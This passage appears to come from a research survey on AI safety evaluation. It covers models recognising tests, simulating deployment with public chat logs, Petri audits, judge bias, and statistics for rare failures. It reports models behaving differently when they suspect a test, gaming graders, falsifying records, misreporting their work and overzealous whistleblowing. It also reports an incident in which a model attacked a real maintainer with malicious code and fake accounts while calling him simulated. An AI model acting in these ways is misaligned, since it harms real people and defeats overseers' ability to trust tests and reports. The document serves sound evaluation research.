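- **Real tasks, real environment:** AISI staff's own sessions with Claude Code.
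- **Real tasks, test environment:** summaries of the tasks from those sessions, run through the imitation.
- **Invented tasks, test environment:** scenarios in which a model could sabotage AI safety research, also run through the imitation.

The first two sets differ in their environment but not in their tasks. When the researchers showed models one transcript from each and asked which was the test, most did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could easily tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the scenarios involved unusually sensitive, high-stakes work. The imitation had removed most of the clues in the environment but not those in the task.

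*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that recognition in open-weight models depended more on whether a task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Adding convincing details to an implausible task may therefore do little to prevent recognition.

A test can still be accurate when clues in the task make the model suspect it is being tested, because the same sensitive work requested by a real researcher might raise the same suspicion and lead to the same behaviour. The distortion comes from suspicions that arise in the test but not in the corresponding real situation. AISI's sample of real situations was narrow, though, and its staff work on testing AI, so their everyday tasks may look more like tests than other people's do.

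The study also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on a model's unprompted mentions of being tested, which can make it seem worse at recognising tests than it is. When reasoning before answering, Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising some of the tests.

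None of the four models that AISI tested sabotaged the research. This is reassuring, but the models could distinguish these scenarios from real work, and a model might commit sabotage only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

### Does recognition change what models do?

Researchers get better evidence by changing a model's recognition of a test than by comparing runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. That comparison can't settle the question, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most or least tempting. One way to change recognition is steering, which strengthens or weakens particular patterns in a model's internal activity.

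Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that weakening a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that misconduct in honeypot tests rose only in some cases. The increase suggests that the model had looked safer because it recognised the tests. But the same pattern might also make the model cautious about suspicious requests, in which case weakening it would cause misconduct by reducing that caution.

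Work by AISI and the research company Goodfire provides similar evidence. According to Bharadwaj's summary, newer open-weight models mention tests more often, and this inflates their safety scores. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between how well open models detect tests and how much their behaviour changes, although it examined the behaviour change in depth in just one model.

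Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 mentioned alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, while misconduct rose or stayed high in many of the tests.

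A model that recognises a test still has to guess which behaviour will score well. If the test checks whether it will refuse a dangerous instruction, it might assume that it should obey. Its guess can also depend on the consequences described in the scenario. In one test, o3 read that a high score would prevent its release. It reasoned more and more about evaluation as training continued, but this increase did not occur in a version where a low score would prevent its release.

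Later alignment training had mixed effects. On a test that tempts o3 to falsify records, reasoning about grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the test about preventing its own release, both increased, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the large improvement on the first test is hard to interpret, because o3 may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may merely have stopped writing about the grader.

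Models can act on a clue that they are being tested without mentioning it. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. Steering made it write code in tests as it would in real use. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models in a similar way, then removed from the models' reasoning every mention of a test that they could detect. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and the other 65 points more often. Both teams trained their models to treat tests differently, so the results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary models.

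### Mistaking real people for part of a test

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it attacked a real, unrelated software project during a cybersecurity test (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The test was meant to run on a simulated network, but the model also had internet access. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

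During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If believing this caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued its task, while another model invented the tool results.

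After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person. But its attack rate didn't fall, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, which the clarifications should have made unnecessary, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore looks more like an excuse for its behaviour than a cause of it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and point out that the model's clearly invalid arguments all supported the same conclusion. For example, it sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year. The results do little to support the idea that the model would have behaved well if it had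 known the truth, although it may have had some grounds for suspicion, since the replay was itself a simulation.

Several other models also continued the attack after saying that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

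Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. Such reasoning sometimes appears during real work too. OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

The researchers also distinguish two suspicions that could distort a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may see no harm in attacking them, so the test could exaggerate how often it would attack real people. It may instead hold back if it thinks someone is testing its alignment, which could make it look safer than it is.

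A larger experiment with 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios is harder to interpret because recognising the test may have made some models behave worse and others better. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, so its rate against real targets might be lower. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attempted the step in 0.3% and 0% of runs. But they suggested they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so their lower attack rates might partly reflect that suspicion.

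The newer models may have better values, or they may just be better at spotting this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. To settle this, researchers would need situations that the newer models don't recognise as tests. They can use real conversations to test ordinary chat, but very few of those would give a model the opportunity for an attack like this one.

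## Can outsiders use public chat logs, and do model-written audits agree with them?

Deployment simulation needs recent conversations with a released model, and normally only the company that runs the model has them. Because these conversations are private, companies usually can't share them with regulators, academics or each other. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds that companies guard their logs for competitive reasons, and that running a free chatbot to collect new ones is expensive. An outsider who wants to check a company's forecasts therefore has to replay conversations from another source.

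### Two public collections

OpenAI has tested one public substitute, WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by putting two free chatbots, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a website where programmers share AI demonstrations. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to the publication of their chats. The researchers collected about a million conversations between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024.

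People who choose an anonymous public chatbot may differ from ChatGPT's usual users. Zhao and colleagues think most of the people in their logs worked in or around IT and others followed links from Reddit. Programmers seem to have influenced the topics less than one might expect, since 62% of a sample of 1,000 conversations opened with a request for help with writing and 7% with one about code. Anonymity may also attract requests that people wouldn't make from a registered account. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6% of user messages, mostly for sexual content. One widely shared prompt for erotic stories appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

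The collection also reflects how people wrote when chatbots were new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that they settled into habitual phrasing within a few conversations, then experimented again when they switched to GPT-4. People who use today's models may have formed different habits. A newer release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its daily traffic, apparently not from ordinary conversation, and uses only the data from before September 2024.

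LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other large public collection, comes from a website where people could try 25 models and compare two side by side.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25 models, with about half of the chats going to one of them, Vicuna-13B |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
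| Messages in English | 53% | 78% |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's filter | 6.1% | 3.1% |

Zheng and colleagues say that most of its users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Scripts may have submitted some of the prompts, since many follow the same template. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the conversations "evaluation sessions". People wrote them, but many of those people were testing a model rather than using it, so WildChat is probably the better sample of everyday use.

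### Checking WildChat against production

Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, reply to their 100,000 WildChat conversations. They used the same grader to measure 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and in roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat rates differed from the production rates by a factor of roughly 3 on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rates. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be from about 1 to 110. The correlation was 0.65, which is modest given that the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. An outsider can use WildChat to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect whether a failure's rate has doubled.

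WildChat is also somewhat useful for comparing models. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their production rates and by their WildChat rates. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones average 0. For comparison, swapping the first and third of five models gives a correlation of 0.6. Williams and colleagues report that WildChat correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two GPT-5 models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

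WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at about the same rate as in production.

However, calculator hacking is one of the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agentic tasks, and errors for those six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The other five are fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and promising to work in the background. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, since 95% of all the estimates were within a factor of 11. Even so, WildChat is least reliable for the categories that account for about three quarters of all the misbehaviour graders flagged in Williams and colleagues' production data for GPT-5.4. Those data come from ChatGPT, where agentic tasks are much less common than in Codex, so WildChat might be even worse at predicting how coding agents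 behave.

### Two publications, two sets of errors

Sheahan and Carroll published their results alongside the paper by Williams and colleagues, but the two give different average errors, shown here as factors.

| | Sheahan and Carroll | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Average error with WildChat | roughly 3 (for the three newest models) | 2.44 |
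| Average error with recent private logs | – | 1.75 |
| WildChat error for misalignment, grader sees the model's reasoning | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| WildChat error for misalignment, grader doesn't see it | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the additional models in their analysis. Such averages also depend heavily on how they are calculated. For example, the private-log forecasts for GPT-5.4 have an ordinary mean error of about 2.6, mainly because the forecast for calculator hacking was very poor. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, is about 1.75.

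Comparing 2.44 with 1.75 is more useful because both figures cover the same three models. Recent private logs gave clearly better forecasts. The last two rows show that hiding a model's chain of thought from the grader made the estimates only somewhat worse, which is encouraging for outsiders, who usually can't see it. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

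A real outsider would face other difficulties. OpenAI ran the WildChat test with the safety software that surrounds its deployed models and with graders it had already validated. Someone using a model through its public API may have neither.

By publishing the rates for each model, companies could give outsiders a better forecast than WildChat's without releasing any conversations. By Williams and colleagues' figures, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives an average error of about 2, which is less than WildChat's 2.44 for the three models. Outsiders would, however, have to trust the company's figures.

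### The agreement with Petri

Researchers can also use a common public set of conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults to look for. They then compared the results with Petri scores that Leike (2026) had published in *Alignment is not solved* to show how Anthropic's and other companies' models were improving.

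Petri, the tool that AISI adapted to test research assistants, instead starts each audit from a "seed", a short description of something to investigate, such as whether a model will encourage a user who is having a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor (the model that plays the user) has up to 30 turns, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else if the model under test resists. A judge then scores up to 38 aspects of behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

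Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. The Spearman correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models came out in the same order. The rankings differed only in the position of one model, which was two places higher in one than in the other. One set of scores came from single replies to ordinary, often trivial messages, and the other came from long, invented conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct.

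### A general disposition or ordinary faults?

One explanation is that models have a general tendency to behave well or badly, in both minor and serious matters. Petrova and Burden found some support for this when they scored 24 models on 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, and a single underlying factor explained 60% of the variation in scores. If that factor is a real disposition, a sample of everyday chats could help predict how a model would behave in a crisis.

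But the factor may have a less interesting explanation. It correlated at 0.72 with a measure of the models' general abilities, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that it could result from developers training for many good behaviours at once. Self-preservation, one of the behaviours that Petri looks for, was almost unrelated to the factor. Jagadeesh and colleagues, who compared models from a single company, also found that their 33 alignment tests were only weakly correlated with one another. Petrova and Burden's models came from nine companies and had pass rates from 43% to 90%, and almost any two tests will agree about models that differ so much.

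The other explanation is that ordinary faults account for most of Petri's total score. A model could get a bad score because it makes things up, follows instructions too readily or judges badly when to refuse, and these faults would also show up in WildChat. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about blackmail or sabotage. In the scores Anthropic published when it launched Petri, overall misalignment ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44, while deceiving the user stayed below about 0.08 and sycophancy below 0.04. Neither of these two faults seems to account for most of the total, but the figures don't show what does.

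A high score in a dramatic scenario may not mean that a model has a seriously worrying disposition. When Anthropic used Petri to study whistleblowing, some models tried to report companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy. The models may have been following the pattern of a story about corporate crime rather than trying to prevent harm.

The agreement could also come from models steadily improving over time. Leike reports that newer models from several companies score better on Anthropic's audits, and Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend on WildChat. If newer models score better on two tests, the tests will rank a mixture of old and new models similarly, even if they rank models released in the same month differently. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in Leike's chart from their release dates.

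Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Ordinary faults and a shared trend seem enough to explain the result, so it is weak evidence that everyday chats can predict serious misconduct. Researchers could test whether they can by comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for behaviours such as self-preservation, using models released at about the same time. If the rankings still agreed, the case for a general disposition would be much stronger.

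### Why the same ranking doesn't give the same rates

Suppose three models misbehave in 10, 20 and 40 of every 100,000 real replies, and an audit gives them scores of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.60. The rankings are identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But the second model misbehaves twice as often as the first in real use, while its audit score is only 10% higher.

Petri's scores can't serve as rates, because they depend on which seeds its developers chose to write. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the share of seeds that could elicit a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary". Adding more seeds about deception would probably raise every model's deception score even if the models stayed the same. The auditor can also go back and try again, which moves the scores further from what a normal user would see.

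The WildChat results for these 15 models aren't validated rates either. Sheahan and Carroll checked WildChat against production using fixed definitions of 19 kinds of misbehaviour, but for these results they let the judge decide what counted as misbehaviour. They also had no production data from other companies. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its conversations were with earlier OpenAI models.

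### Could the judge have favoured its own company?

GPT-5.4 judged replies from both OpenAI's models and competitors' models. It wasn't told which model had written each reply, but that may do little to prevent bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own answers higher than other judges did, and that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. A judge may prefer answers that resemble what it would have written. OpenAI's models also learn similar rules about what is acceptable, so a GPT judge could overlook a fault that it shares with the model it is judging.

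Evidence from other tests is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which they did. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of such favouritism, and Petrova and Burden found negligible bias when Claude judged Claude models.

Sheahan and Carroll repeated their comparison with o3 as the judge, and only five of the 105 pairs of models changed places. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence, since Anthropic ran those audits and had no reason to favour OpenAI. If the WildChat judge had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, they should have ranked higher on WildChat than in Anthropic's audits, but at most one model moved by more than one place. A smaller bias could still have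 made OpenAI's failure rates look too low without changing the order. Having judges from several companies score the same replies would help reveal such a bias.

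## How can a representative sample reveal rare and severe failures?

A random sample of real conversations can measure common failures well, but the most harmful failures may be too rare to appear in it. Suppose a model fails in a share *r* of conversations. Each conversation in a random sample goes well with probability 1 − *r*, so all *n* of them go well with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Therefore:

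chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

| How often the failure occurs | Sample of 10,000 | Sample of 100,000 | Sample of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A developer who checks a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. But if people have 100 million conversations with the released model, the failure will occur about ten times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make unlikely events certain to happen eventually.

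### What a clean sample rules out

A sample with no failures still limits how high the failure rate can be. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *r* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the "rule of three":

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

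If a sample of a million conversations contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 300 failures in 100 million conversations.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of passing the test.

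These limits assume that the cases are independent. Test prompts often come from a few templates, and logs contain many conversations from the same people. With *m* cases per group and a correlation of *ρ* between cases in the same group, the sample is worth roughly:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

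A tester must also state what they counted, such as prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts in one test. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The total could have been between four and 20, so the failure rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

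### Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily

A developer can find more failures with the same effort by looking where they are most likely. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Let *W*(*h*) be stratum *h*'s share of all traffic, *n*(*h*) the number of conversations sampled from it, and *x*(*h*) the number of failures among them. Then:

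estimated failure rate = Σ *W*(*h*) × *x*(*h*)/*n*(*h*)

Weighting by *W*(*h*) corrects for having sampled some strata more heavily than others.

Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a classifier flags 1% of all conversations, including 80% of the failures. The developer samples 10,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations.

| | Share of traffic | True failures per 100,000 | Failures expected in 10,000 |
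|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 80 | 8 |
| Unflagged | 99% | about 0.2 | 0.02 |

The developer will probably find about eight failures, all of them flagged. A uniform sample of 20,000 would contain 0.2 failures on average. With eight failures, the estimated overall rate is 0.01 × 8/10,000 + 0.99 × 0/10,000, or 0.8 per 100,000, which is close to the true rate of 1 per 100,000.

However, the developer doesn't know that the classifier catches 80% of failures. If they find no failures in 10,000 unflagged conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the failure rate in unflagged traffic. The overall rate could therefore be about 30 per 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate. A uniform sample of 20,000 would most likely contain no failures, which would give an upper limit of only 15 per 100,000. Stratified sampling finds about 40 times as many failures here, but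 it is worse at ruling out a high rate because only half the sample covers the unflagged traffic. Reducing the upper limit for that traffic to 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 unflagged conversations with no failures.

The unflagged sample is also the only way to catch failures that the classifier misses. A classifier trained on known failures may give a low score to a new kind of failure, and a developer who checked only flagged conversations would never find it.

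### Finding the conversations worth checking

OpenAI chooses data for safety tests using a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which it describes as a combination of logistic classifiers and reasoning models that finds high-value data. A logistic classifier is a simple statistical model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category. It can score millions of conversations with little compute once software has converted each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A reasoning model can judge a conversation more carefully but needs far more compute. The word "recursively" suggests that the process repeats, with the reasoning model's verdicts on one batch helping the classifier choose the next.

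A sample chosen this way should contain a far higher proportion of failures than ordinary traffic, so its raw failure rate would greatly overstate how common they are. Developers can correct for this if they record each conversation's chance of selection. A failure that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection then counts as 50 failures. This works only if every conversation has some chance of selection.

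Users' reactions can also point to failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search stored ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged. The models then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

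In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user complained about losing all their data. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue. Each offer was harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user.

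Doubling the rate of violations is a modest gain compared with the stratified example, where flagged conversations failed 80 times as often as the average conversation. But searching for unhappy users doesn't require anyone to define the failure beforehand, so it can reveal kinds of failure that no classifier has been trained to recognise. It will probably miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery, and many that harm only other people. It also depends on the user's next message, which deployment simulation doesn't produce.

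OpenAI used sentiment only to decide which conversations to examine and not as a training target, which could have encouraged sycophancy.

### Rare replies and rare situations

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. Since models choose their words partly at random, every conversation might carry a one-in-a-million risk. Or one conversation in a million might put the model in a situation where it always fails. If the risk is the same everywhere, a developer can study it by generating many replies to any conversation, but if it comes from a rare situation, extra replies to ordinary conversations won't help.

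Repeated sampling shows that many models have a hidden risk of the first kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled each word according to its probability and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

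Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a less safe variant of the same model. They made the variant by steering the original towards harmful answers. It produces harmful replies often, and they weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This is called importance sampling. For *k* replies from the variant:

estimated chance of harm = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*i*) × *T*(*i*)/*U*(*i*)

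Here *h*(*i*) is 1 if reply *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *T*(*i*) is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and *U*(*i*) is the probability that the unsafe variant would. For example, suppose half of the variant's replies are harmful, and it is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful reply. Of 500 replies from the variant, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

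The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It works badly if the variant fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original usually leaks dangerous information by translating a document, while the variant usually leaks it by answering a direct question. A sample of the variant's replies might contain no translations, and the estimate would then be far too low.

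*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. If there are six increasingly dangerous stages, and a model has a 10% chance of reaching each one once it has reached the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a million. A tester can estimate each 10% chance from a fairly small sample.

These methods let a tester use fewer replies per request, but the choice of requests still matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from less than one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore reveal little about a slightly different one.

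The researchers also tested the method only on single messages, most of them harmful, and only on models without a chain of thought. They suggest applying it to a realistic distribution of ordinary prompts to see how much it can improve forecasts of models' behaviour in use. Outsiders would struggle to do this with a commercial model, because the method requires access to the model's parameters.

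### Forecasting the worst request

If dangerous requests are rare, a developer can try to predict them from the most dangerous requests in a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a request's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert *p* into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

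They then plot the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that these points should often lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of the worst request in a much larger set.

Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. The developer can forecast these risks without having seen a request nearly as dangerous.

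Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using 100,000 model-written requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. With 900 requests, they predicted the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that accurate. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time and overestimated it more often.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a small part of the total risk. In a smaller experiment that sampled full replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

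The method assumes that the requests in the test come from the same distribution as those in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows why a matching distribution may not be enough. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. The line will then describe only the common kinds of prompt, even if both sets come from the same distribution. The forecast also fails if the points curve away from the line beyond the range of the test.

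The method was also tested on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, by measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. Forecasts had tended to be somewhat too high for model-written requests about a single substance, which were less varied than these prompts from real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its failures easier to predict. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, then train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from one to the other. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of about three. However, a model might learn to score well on the chosen measure of risk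 without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measures that the training didn't use.

### When is a clean test evidence of safety?

Kaur sets out three conditions that a test must meet before anyone can use it to draw conclusions about a model after release:

1. Statistical sufficiency: the sample is large enough to detect the failure rate that matters.
2. Distributional validity: the test cases represent the situations the model will meet in use.
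3. Structural generalisation: the model passes because it avoids the harm in general, and not because it recognises particular wordings.

A large sample cannot make up for unrepresentative test cases. If every failure occurs in situations that the test almost never includes, a model can pass a very long test and still fail most of the time in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries come from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still represent real attackers well.

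A random sample of recent conversations comes much closer to meeting the second condition, but it may be too small to meet the first. The third condition matters for both. A model might refuse a dangerous request but answer the same request in the past tense, and a sample with no past-tense requests would not reveal this.

The value of a clean result also depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails at a certain rate or at half that rate. The table shows how the result of a 520-prompt test changes the odds that the higher rate is correct.

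| Higher rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | multiplied by 0.07 | multiplied by 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | multiplied by 0.77 | multiplied by 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | multiplied by 0.97 | multiplied by 1.95 |

For rare failures, a clean result hardly changes the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles them. Kaur also points out that at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Both results are evidence that the model is safer, though, because a developer would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at that rate.

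### What hard tests and random samples can each show

A deliberately hard test can prove that a model is capable of a serious failure by producing one reproducible case. No number of conversations without a failure can prove that the model would never fail. Hard tests, such as honeypot tests, can also cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. For these reasons, Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for extreme risks.

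A hard test that finds nothing can also be good evidence that a model is acceptable, if the tester knows how often the test succeeds against dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. But if the team would succeed against 85% of acceptable models and still 90% of dangerous ones, the odds fall by only a third. Kaur notes that developers could measure the success rate against dangerous models by using a model known to have the flaw, but that almost none report it. The rate against acceptable models is harder to measure because it requires models known to be acceptable.

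Hard tests can't show how often a failure will happen. Jones and colleagues warn that a determined search may find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and may miss others because it is aimed at the wrong place. Random samples measure frequency directly, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as calculator hacking.

Developers can use a representative sample to study a rare failure when the situation that leads to it is much more common than the failure itself. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 conversations a model comes across a password it shouldn't use, and that it misuses the password in 1% of these cases. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so a random sample of a million conversations would contain one failure on average, but about 100 conversations with a password. If the developer finds these and has the model answer each of them 100 times, the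 model will misuse a password in about 100 of the 10,000 replies. The estimated rate of misuse still depends on only 100 situations.

If a situation never appears in the sample, the developer has to invent examples of it, but can still use the sample to estimate how common it could be. If none of a million sampled conversations contains the situation, it probably occurs in at most three in a million, or 300 in 100 million. If the model fails in 20% of realistic invented examples, the developer should allow for up to about 60 failures in 100 million conversations. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in invented examples as in real ones, and that people don't start using the model differently.

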